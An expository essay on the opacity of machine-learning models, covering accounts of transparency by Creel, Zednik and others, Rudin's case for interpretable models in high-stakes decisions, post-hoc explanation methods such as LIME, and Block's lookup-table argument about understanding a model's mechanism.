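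Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access. Its opening example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists there have considered using deep neural networks for this task. They would own the network and could inspect every number in it, but they could not reconstruct why it had discarded a particular collision. Some physicists, who want to be able to check and understand this software, have called the change "a nightmare".

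### Algorithm, code and run

Creel argues that there are three separate things to know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

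The word "functional" can mislead because it is used in two nearly opposite senses. Boxes A and C compute the same function, but functional transparency in Creel's sense includes knowing that Box A subtracts and Box C looks up a row in a table. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) call an interpretation functional if it concerns the whole relation between input and output, and they contrast it with a mechanistic one.

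Creel has examples of people lacking each kind of knowledge:

- **Algorithm.** Climate scientists build large models by joining smaller ones of the oceans, ice and clouds. Where the parts do not fit, programmers add patches that work but have no basis in theory. After enough of these, the program may no longer follow the tidy algorithm that its builders would describe.
- **Code.** Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed, although the algorithm was familiar.
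- **Run.** Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of telescopes carried by balloons. The algorithm and the code may both be faultless, and the data still come out wrong.

A typing error at a bank could also cause the last kind of problem. Suppose an applicant earns 65 and owes 20, so Box A should give her a score of 25 and approve the loan. If a clerk types her income as 56, the score comes out at 16 and the program refuses the loan. An engineer couldn't find the cause by studying only the rule and the code, because the mistake is in the input.

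In 2004, Humphreys hoped that people could make a process transparent by breaking it into steps and checking each one, alone and in combination. Creel replies that people can often follow the steps, but that doing so is often not very useful. Someone with a network's weights could trace how thousands of units respond to one photograph and so predict how the network will classify it, but still not know why it classified the photograph correctly or how much each unit contributed. Tracing one path also reveals little about the others. Anybody can follow how a program returns an error message when a field is blank, even if the rest of the program is incomprehensible.

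Creel does not think that people need all three kinds of transparency for every purpose. Researchers at Google wanted to know which features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells, so they adjusted random images step by step towards whatever the network classified as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms attached. Presumably the training data had few photographs of dumbbells without an arm holding them, and engineers can deal with that by adding photographs of dumbbells without arms, without finding the units responsible. Creel counts this as run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training data. That stretches her definition, which was about a program's behaviour on one occasion, unless training counts as the occasion.

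### Who is asking

Zednik starts from the people involved instead of the program. He takes a list of roles from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who used a loan program as their example, and asks what each person needs to know to do their job or exercise their rights. He sorts the answers using a scheme from David Marr, a vision researcher who argued in 1982 that explaining any information-processing system involves several different questions.

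Marr used a supermarket cash register as one example of his three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds prices, because addition suits shopping, where the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, perhaps digit by digit from the right, carrying as it goes. The implementational level covers where this happens, which is in specific gears or chips.

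In Zednik's version, a what-question asks for the program's function. A why-question asks whether that function matches some regularity in the world, such as a tendency of people with low incomes to default. A how-question asks for the states the program passes through between input and output, and a where-question for the physical parts that hold them. The loan example then works out like this:

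| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | What | A date of birth goes in with the year first, and the output is a risk score |
| Employee who makes the decision | Why | A score of 0.794 indicates a high risk of default |
| Applicant | Why | Her low income counted against her |
| Past customer whose records trained the program | Why | Which facts about him those records contain |
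| Regulator | Why | Whether the program associates a foreign birthplace with risk |
| Software engineer | How | The categories that the program computes on the way to a score |
| Hardware engineer | Where | The component that stores or processes a given piece of data |

The table doesn't list the weights, even for the software engineer. Zednik thinks they would seldom help her, because she cannot tell in advance whether changing one weight will alter everything the program does or nothing noticeable. She would learn more from finding a category that the program had learned. His hypothetical example is a category that roughly corresponds to being foolhardy and includes an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme.

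He concludes, contrary to the black-box metaphor, that several of these people should be "looking out" at the world in which the program learned and now operates, rather than into the program. He illustrates this with a story, probably untrue, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It did well on its photographs because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. The officer who has to decide whether to fire needs to know that the network is responding to the weather, but doesn't need to know how it detects a cloud.

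Looking in and looking out are harder to separate than this suggests. If answering a why-question means showing that the program's function matches something in the world, somebody must first know the function. A regulator who studied only borrowers and their repayments would never discover that Box B refuses everyone from one postcode. She would have to test an application from that postcode or read the code. Zednik partly concedes this in his conclusion, where he says that examiners ask how-questions too.

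The purpose of an explanation also matters, even when the person and the question stay the same. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses the short messages Amazon uses to explain its recommendations, such as that people who bought one product also bought another. If Amazon wants the message to increase sales, it can try several versions and keep the one that sells the most. The message doesn't have to describe the program accurately, so the program's opacity is no obstacle. But if Amazon wants customers to understand how it chooses recommendations, the same message explains very little.

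### What the network has learned

An engineer could know everything about how the tank network was trained and still not know that it had learned about the weather. Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its own function in response to data during training. What-opacity concerns what it has learned as a result, and Boge holds that it cannot be reduced to how-opacity. Greif draws the distinction a little differently, between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. On either description, progress on one problem may not bring progress on the other.

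Greif thinks the difficulty of saying what a model represents has a more basic cause than the model's size. A scientist who builds a physical model chooses each part because it resembles some part of the thing she is studying. Computer models of a storm and of a tumour run on the same few elementary operations, such as addition, and no single operation resembles a raindrop or a cell. A computer model can represent something only through its structure as a whole, which someone then has to interpret.

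This can't be enough to make a model opaque in practice, because it is also true of Box A. Box A's subtraction is easy to understand because a programmer labelled one number "income" and the other "debt". The numbers inside a trained network have no labels, and a large network has too many of them for anyone to work out what each one represents by inspection.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company publishes every weight of a large network. The network is no longer secret, but Burrell's problem of scale remains. Humphreys's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the network is still opaque. If the relevant elements are the weights, and having the file counts as knowing them, the network is transparent to anyone who downloads it, which is hard to believe. If the relevant elements are the categories the network has learned, the network is as opaque as before, because the file doesn't list them.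 Creel's account handles this case better, because it allows that a person with the file can trace any calculation and still lack functional transparency if they don't know what rules the calculations amount to.

Suppose a bank keeps Box A's formula as a trade secret. The program is then opaque to the applicant on Humphreys's definition, though the bank could change that by telling her the formula in one sentence. It is also opaque to her on Zednik's account, since she can't find out which facts counted against her. Creel's account doesn't help her, because it was never meant to cover cases where the only obstacle is secrecy. If she could submit unlimited imaginary applications, she might work out the formula. She would find that the program starts to approve at an income of 60 with a debt of 20, at 62 with a debt of 21, and at 64 with a debt of 22. She would have to assume that the pattern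 continues and that it holds in every postcode.

The definitions differ most over Box C, the table with 4,040,100 rows. Creel's three kinds of transparency are all easy to get, since the algorithm is to look up the row, the code is short, and a log could record each run. Creel also discusses a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who asks whether a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Box C passes because there is hardly any calculation to work through. Yet an engineer who knows all this can tell a rejected applicant only that her row contains "decline".

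Humphreys's definition could classify Box C as either transparent or opaque. If the relevant elements are the steps, Box C is transparent, because there are only two and anyone can know them. If they are the rows, it is opaque to people. Reading one row per second without sleep would take a person nearly 47 days, and they would not remember the rows afterwards. The applicant wants to know the pattern in the rows, which is that approval requires an income of at least twice the debt plus 20. That pattern is a fact about Box C's function, but no step in its mechanism uses it, so even a complete account of the mechanism would leave it out.

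Many people use large models only through a company's interface. Both secrecy and scale make the models opaque to them. Releasing the weights would remove only the secrecy, and the company's own engineers, who already have the weights, are in much the same position as the physicists at the collider. Users also lack run transparency, which the company may have. If the product combines several models, a user may not know which one produced the answer. Zednik points out that users can also have reason to ask where-questions, because privacy law varies with the country where a company processes their data.

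A human loan officer is harder to classify. Zednik observes that people are opaque in the same sense as trained networks, since nobody knows exactly how they work, and Marr devised his questions partly for brains. The officer is opaque to applicants, and very probably to herself, by Humphreys's definition. Creel's categories do not fit, because there is no code to read. But applicants don't usually feel they are dealing with a black box, because they can ask the officer for a reason and get one. That reason may not be what actually led to the decision, and a trained program that printed plausible reasons would raise the same doubt.

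Beisbart (2026) sees two ways to clarify the term "opacity". People could use it for all the difficulties they have in achieving various things with machine learning, or reserve it for one specific problem that explains many of the others. The cases above favour the broader meaning. The only thing a trade secret and a table of four million rows have in common is that someone wants an explanation and lacks the knowledge to give it. This works as a definition of opacity, as long as anyone who calls a model opaque also says to whom and for which question.

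### When mistakes are costly

Zednik's account suggests that the person and the question together determine how much transparency is needed. Sullivan denies this in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Her argument rests on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Many philosophers of science hold that the evidence a scientist should demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly accepting a claim does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, for example, accepting it is the better choice only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

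Sullivan applies this to two similarly built networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The other, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces. Wang and Kosinski offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. To learn from either network, a scientist has to establish which dependence it relies on and that this dependence holds in the world.

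Doctors have good evidence that the look of a mole matters, but the idea that a face reveals someone's character or sexuality is scientifically controversial, and earlier versions of it helped to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that before scientists accept the second network's findings, they need stronger outside evidence and a more detailed and reliable account of how the network reaches them. They should use a dependable method of inspecting it even if a rough one needs much less computing power. Inspection made a difference in this case because maps of the image areas that most influenced the network showed that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, whereas the theory was about the shape of the face.

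The argument shows that stakes affect how sure people should be before they accept an account of a model, but not that stakes affect how much they know. Two engineers with the same knowledge of the same network are equally well informed, even if one works on handwriting and the other on parole.

A more direct objection is that high stakes may sometimes make transparency less important. Sullivan mentions this possibility in a footnote and cites Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who defend trusting computations on evidence that they are reliable. A patient with a suspicious mole might reasonably prefer a program that is right more often to one that her doctor can follow. Sullivan answers that she is concerned with explanation and understanding, not with whether to use a model. That protects her argument, but the objection still applies to a hospital that has to choose a program.

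A case from Sullivan's companion chapter suggests that the hospital should still be careful. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that those at low risk could recover at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. A more readable model, which learned rules from the same data, rated patients with asthma as having a very low risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have deprived them of the treatment that kept them alive. More tests on the same records would not have exposed the mistake, since everyone in them had been treated in hospital. The researchers inferred from the readable model that the network had probably learned the same thing, so they kept the network out of use. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody had examined the network itself.

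## Objections to calling models black boxes

The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural network without opening it, because a readable model trained on the same records had already revealed the danger. Critics of the black-box complaint can cite cases like this. Some of them think that "interpretable", the usual word for a model that people can understand, has no settled meaning. Others say that people who complain about black boxes have often chosen to use one, or that the usual explanations don't show how the model works. Still others think that the facts worth knowing are mostly outside the model.

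### A word with too many meanings

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many researchers called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. He traced the demand for interpretability to a gap between what developers measure and what people want. Developers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with known answers. An employer who uses a model to choose staff also wants the choices to be ethical and legal, which is hard to express as a number. People ask for an interpretation in the hope that it will cover what the score leaves out.

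People want interpretable models for different purposes, such as discovering causes, checking for unfair treatment or judging whether a model will work in new conditions, and a model that is suitable for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. The American credit-scoring company FICO has used a simple weighted formula partly because it is interpretable. But borrowers who know what counts can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. For example, they can ask for a higher credit limit and spend no more than before, which improves their debt ratio.

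Lipton also found several meanings of "transparent", and a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, does not beat a neural network on all of them:

| Possible meaning of "transparent" | Linear model | Deep neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the whole calculation | Only if it has few inputs | Only if it is very small |
| Each input and parameter has a plain meaning | Only if the inputs do | The inputs often do, but the parameters rarely do |
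| Training provably leads to a single solution | Yes | No |

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that shows how much the number of inputs matters. Other researchers had built a linear model with 7,705 variables to predict whether the New York police would find a weapon on someone they stopped. They cut it to 98 variables and finally to three, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. An officer could add up the three-variable score in his head, which nobody could do with the original model.

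Lipton concluded that anyone who claims interpretability should choose a definition and show that the model meets it, not that people should stop asking for it. Räz (2023) takes a similar approach to several types of regression, examining how their interpretability varies with their generality. One of these types is the generalised additive model, which adds together a separate curve for each input. A reader can look at the curve for income without thinking about debt, but the model would miss any effect that appears only when the two combine.

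Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes that there is an important black-box problem at all. She argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. She also claims that people can often solve those problems without it. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's program treats women worse than men could test it without knowing what any parameter does. The regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and then compare how often men and women with similar repayment records get loans.

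The best reply is that such tests reveal only what somebody thought to look for. The bank's tests missed Box B's excluded postcode, and more tests on the pneumonia records would have missed the danger to patients with asthma. *Machine learning in medicine* adds a legal reason to pursue interpretability alongside testing. It argues that precedents on medical negligence become problematic if a program's recommendation has the same standing as a person's instruction. These replies show why someone who doesn't know what to test for might want to look inside the model, though they don't refute Krishnan's claim about what people can often do.

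The vagueness of "interpretable" is also easy to avoid. A regulator can ask a precise question about a program's mechanism, such as whether it uses postcodes, without defining the word.

### Using a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) agrees that black boxes do harm but denies that people have to use them. Some black boxes are too complicated for anyone to understand, and others are secret. In both cases, she argues, people making decisions about parole or medical treatment should use a model that people can read instead of attaching an explanation to a black box.

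Her main example is COMPAS, a secret reoffending score that American courts use and a company called Equivant owns. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS turns a defendant's answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. One question is whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison.

A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

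1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Angelino and colleagues tested lists like this one on 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 or 2014, counting any new charge within two years as reoffending. They divided the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after learning it from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. Both results varied by about two points from one part to another, so the two methods were about equally accurate. The lists differed slightly from the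 one above. Most gave the ages in the second rule as 21 to 22, and some had an extra rule for ages 23 to 25.

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest sum of its error rate on the training records and a penalty for each rule. The penalty here was 0.005, so CORELS kept a rule only if it corrected at least half a per cent of the training records, or about 31 people. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program drops a partial list as soon as it can prove that no completion would beat the best list so far. When the search ends, it has proved that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower sum on the training records. The proof does not cover other kinds of model, but Angelino and colleagues found that random forests were no more accurate on these data.

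Rudin thinks it is a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a model they can read. If the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past convictions, she says, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did.

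People can also make mistakes when they use a complicated score. If clerks get 1 per cent of the answers they enter wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about three-quarters of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one. Rudin adds that COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but some may not know that the score leaves it out. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people with long criminal records whose COMPAS scores for violence were low. Without the formula, an outsider can't tell whether a score like that comes from the formula or from a typing error.

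However, COMPAS is a less helpful example than it first seems. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it is secret rather than too complicated for people to understand. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend almost as accurately as COMPAS did (62 per cent against 65 per cent). Perhaps the records contain little that would help anyone predict reoffending, in which case a complicated model could not do better than a simple one. A tie on this task is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as recognising tumours in photographs, where deep networks have made large gains. Rudin believes that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into those networks without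 losing accuracy, but that is a weaker claim than saying a short list of rules would be enough.

Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of her proposal, in which an organisation must prove that no interpretable model comes close to the black box's accuracy before using it. This would probably rule out black boxes for such decisions almost entirely, because nobody could provide the proof. CORELS can support such a proof for one family of rule lists, but Rudin says that "interpretable" means different things in different fields, so there is no complete set of models to search. Her milder suggestion, that organisations should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, wouldn't require this proof.

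Writing about medicine, Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, supports Rudin's remedy of using interpretable models, but for a narrower reason. He thinks opacity is a problem only to the extent that it threatens two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He compares explaining the black box, relying on evidence that it is reliable, and designing an interpretable model from the start, and finds the last most promising. One of Rudin's examples illustrates the first purpose. A network that read chest X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine used. Such a network could do well at one hospital and badly at the next. But if neither purpose is at risk, Grote's account gives no reason to object to a black box, whereas Rudin would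 still want an interpretable model for any high-stakes decision where it would perform equally well.

The two sides disagree more sharply when the readable model really is less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a readable model may still do patients more good, because the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, and that preferring the more accurate black box may be a "lethal prejudice". Lipton worries instead that hospitals may give up accuracy only because doctors distrust new methods. Which model is better probably depends on how much accuracy would be lost and whether doctors make better decisions with the readable one.

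Rudin's objection is weak when applied to large language models. Her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, and text is not structured that way. No known readable model can summarise a contract or answer questions as a language model does. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, doubts that explanation will ever catch up with the growth of these models, though he finds this less worrying than it sounds.

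The objection still applies to some uses of language models. A bank that uses one to approve or refuse loans based on income and debt has chosen an opaque model for a job that a formula like Box A's might do as well. The bank could instead use the language model only to pick out facts from an applicant's letter, and then apply a published rule to them. Anyone could then check the rule, but they still couldn't check why the model had, for example, read "between jobs" as unemployed.

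### Explanations that leave the box shut

Many researchers who keep a black-box model add a post-hoc explanation to it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method designed to explain any model's predictions one at a time without looking inside the model. Suppose a program has flagged a letter as fraudulent. LIME makes many copies of the letter with different words missing and runs the program on each. It then fits a simple formula that estimates the program's outputs by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights of the words present. Copies that closely resemble the original count most in the fitting.

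In symbols, f(z) is the program's output for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple formula's. LIME looks for the weights that make this total, taken over all the copies, as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts about 37 per cent as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance counts about 2 per cent as much. LIME also limits how many words can have weights, because a list of thousands would be hard to learn from.

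A small example shows what such a formula can miss. Program M flags a letter only if it contains both "urgent" and "overseas". Program N adds a third of a point for each of the two words. LIME tries the four possible versions of a letter that contains both:

| Words left in | Score from M | Score from N |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2/3 |
| "Urgent" only | 0 | 1/3 |
| "Overseas" only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

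If all four versions count equally, the best simple formula gives each word a weight of 1/3 for both programs, so somebody who saw only the weights would think that M and N worked in the same way. But the formula matches N exactly, while for M it is off by 1/3 on three of the four versions. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing the estimate to the user.

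They also found that such explanations can expose faults. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had most influenced the prediction, only 3 still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

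Another test used a model that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of test messages from the same collection, but on only 57 per cent of a new set of web pages. Again without opening the model, LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare the simple formulas produced by methods such as LIME to the approximate models scientists use. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where it fails, while the person who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where that explanation fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that most such methods are at best "locally reliable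 but globally misleading", though an expert who knows their limits can use them to work out what would happen if the input changed.

One example of the difficulty is a person deciding whether a creature is a bee. If it has six legs and four wings, he says yes. If it has three wings, he assumes it lost one, but if it has two, he may decide it is a fly. He would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for wings describes how he judges, because the effect of losing a wing depends on how many the creature has already lost and on how many legs it has.

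An imitation can also lead people to accuse a program of something it may not do. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, they found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. They also fitted a formula that included race to the scores. Rudin says they were wrong to conclude from this formula that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so a formula that uses race can imitate a program that doesn't. The CORELS lists do not use race, yet their errors fell on black and white defendants much as COMPAS's did. None of this shows that COMPAS ignores race, since the company keeps its formula secret. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) maintains that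 the findings were not validated but says the secrecy may still violate defendants' right to due process.

The objection to post-hoc explanations is correct, since a method like LIME doesn't open the model. Its defenders can answer that it was never meant to, and that a student who uses it to notice that a classifier relies on snow in the background has learned something important. But LIME still doesn't reveal the mechanism. The objection strengthens the case for opening models because it rules out an easier substitute.

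### What is outside the box

In 1999, the sociologist Bruno Latour used "blackboxing" to describe how the work behind machines and theories is "made invisible by its own success". While a projector works, a lecturer thinks only about the slides. If it breaks down, he finds out that it has many parts and that he depends on a technician. On this view, people close a box by ceasing to ask about it, and they lose sight of other people's work as well as the parts inside. For example, looking under the bonnet of an electric car would reveal the battery but not the mine that supplied its lithium.

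Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford applied a related idea to algorithms in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They disputed the assumption that people who can see into a system will understand it and be able to hold someone responsible for it. A company can publish so much material that nobody finds the important part, or change the system after publishing. An applicant who learns exactly why a lender refused her still has no power over the lender if she has nowhere to complain. Ananny and Crawford wanted investigators to examine the whole system, including the people who run it.

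Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that the black-box metaphor itself is misleading because it makes an algorithm look like a sealed object with its politics hidden inside, separate from the institutions that built and use it. They compare looking for an algorithm's political meaning in its code to the error made by a visitor in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story, who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. They add that people can understand a system politically without opening it. For example, drivers have worked out how to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

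These critics are right that opening Box B would not reveal who decided to exclude a postcode, or why. To find that out, someone would have to interview staff and read the bank's records. But they would first have to know that the exclusion exists, and the quickest way to discover it is to read the program. Similarly, the Uber drivers can learn when prices tend to rise, but a driver who sees only his own fares can't tell whether the algorithm offers other drivers more for the same trip. Whether a program uses someone's postcode or race is a question about the program, even though it has political consequences.

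Demichelis (2024; English translation 2026) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that a system's outputs can tell us more than its mechanisms, although neither will tell us everything. He starts from Wittgenstein's view that people learn what a word means from examples of its use, and that no complete set of rules tells them when to apply it. Diogenes is said to have answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by producing a plucked cockerel. Developers train networks on examples because they could not write down rules for recognising a cat, and Demichelis concludes that nobody should expect to find such a rule inside the network. He also holds that it makes no sense to ask why a particular neuron gives a particular result.

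The first conclusion is plausible, but the claim about neurons doesn't follow from it. Even if no rule defines a cat, there may still be a fact about which parts of a photograph a network compares and in what order. Hupkes and colleagues asked what value a network was carrying halfway through a sum, and the question had an answer. Arithmetic has rules, so it is an easier case than language. Whether similar questions can be answered about a language model is an empirical matter.

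### What remains of the demand

Two of these objections are right that opening a model is unnecessary, each in a limited range of cases. A court can replace a black box with a readable model if the readable one predicts equally well, as it does for reoffending. Krishnan is also right that people don't need to see a model's mechanism if they can achieve their aim by testing it from outside and know what to test for.

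The other objections only narrow the demand for interpretability. Lipton's argument implies that anyone who asks for an interpretable model should say what they want to find out. The social critics show that some of the answers depend on a company's records or a regulator's powers, which inspecting the model would not reveal. The demand still mostly applies to large language models, because no readable model can replace them, nobody can test more than a tiny share of the texts that people might type into them, and a formula fitted to their outputs does not show what produced those outputs.

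## The argument that understanding a model requires opening it

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often take it for granted that nobody can understand a model without opening it. An argument for this view has four premises:

1. Understanding a model includes knowing how it would behave in cases that nobody has tested, and why.
2. A record of tests fits several functions unless it covers every possible input, and any one function fits several mechanisms.
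3. These differences matter to people who want to predict what the model will do, repair it or judge what it is capable of.
4. Only examining the model's insides, and intervening on them, can settle which function and which mechanism it has.

Intervening means changing something inside the model to see whether the output changes. Examining a model may not be enough, because a program can compute numbers it never uses. Suppose a programmer left a line in Box A that stores the sum of the applicant's income and debt. An engineer who only read the program's memory might think the sum affected the decision. If she changed the stored sum and the decision stayed the same, she would know the sum had no effect on it.

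### What the three boxes support

The first premise draws on a distinction philosophers have made since Aristotle between "knowledge that" and "knowledge why", or description and explanation (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). A clerk with a printout of all 4,040,100 of Box A's answers could say what the program would do with any application, but most people would not say that she understood the program. The physicists Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem, however, refused to judge scientific theories by how well they explain, and someone who agreed with them could delete "and why" from the premise.

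A bigger difficulty is that a "why" question can have two kinds of answer. The bank could tell a refused applicant which rule her application failed to meet, which is the same for Boxes A and C, or what steps the program took, which differ. A fair version of the premise has to allow either answer, because allowing only the steps would assume what the argument is meant to prove.

The second premise is secure. The bank's tests did not distinguish Box A from Box B, and Moore's theorem extends this point to any finite experiment. No test could distinguish Box A from Box C.

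The third premise is true, but each pair of boxes supports only part of it. The difference between A and B matters for prediction, since a bank that mistook B for A would be wrong about 8,281 applications. Mistaking C for A would not affect the bank's predictions as long as incomes and debts stay within the range that both boxes accept.

Knowing which box the program is matters a great deal for repair. Suppose the program has wrongly refused an applicant who earns 60 and owes 20. If the program is Box A, the formula must be wrong. Perhaps somebody typed the pass mark as 21, in which case the program is refusing all 9,100 applications that score exactly 20. If the program is Box C, the mistake may be a single misprinted row. An engineer who doesn't know which box she has can't tell whether the program is making one error or 9,100.

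Boxes A and C also differ in capacity, because only Box A can handle incomes above 200. So this example supports opening a model to repair it or to judge its capacities. It gives someone who only wants to know what the model will do next no reason to open it.

### Block's machine

Block used the machine that converses by searching a stored list of conversations to argue against a definition of conversational intelligence. Under that definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types. The definition came from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block's machine meets the definition, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

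He supported this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second in one game and first in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. His moves look brilliant until somebody learns the method, which he found in a comic book. People then stop giving him credit for the moves, even though the moves are the same.

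Block claimed only that at least one kind of process, replaying what someone else thought of earlier, rules out intelligence. He thought an intelligent system could work differently from people. If Martians talked, traded and wrote films as humans do, but processed information quite differently, he would still count them as intelligent.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself made a rough estimate of its size. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also described a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might type. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still about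 10⁷⁵⁰.

Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it. This is a good answer to someone who defends the definition, but it is less help to someone examining a real program, because a real program can't be a machine that is physically impossible.

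Shieber (2006) uses this gap to argue that the Turing test can rule out machines like Block's if people accept statistical proof in place of logical proof and make weak assumptions about what anyone could build. His longer paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), estimates that even a machine as large as the universe would run out of stored replies in less than a minute. If he is right, people can learn something about a program's mechanism without opening it, because a long and sensible conversation shows that the program isn't retrieving its replies from a complete list.

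A complete list of conversations would not fit in the universe, but that doesn't rule out a program that combines stored conversations with other methods. Block suggested a machine with a fairly small stock of conversations and some general tricks. He thought it might do as well in the test as most people would, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts even that the list machine is unintelligent. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could convert it into a table of all its replies, without any person having to think of them. McDermott holds that anyone who grants the first program a mind should also grant one to the table, because the table is an optimised form of the same program.

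The bank could have made Box C by running Box A on every application and storing the answers. Someone might then say that Box C has the capacity to subtract, because subtraction produced every row, or that it doesn't, because nothing in it subtracts now. Either way, an engineer who wants to raise the pass mark has to correct the table row by row.

### Simple machines that look clever

People who see only behaviour also tend to credit a system with more intelligence than it has. Block's example was a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words and responded to the one it ranked highest. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in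 private.

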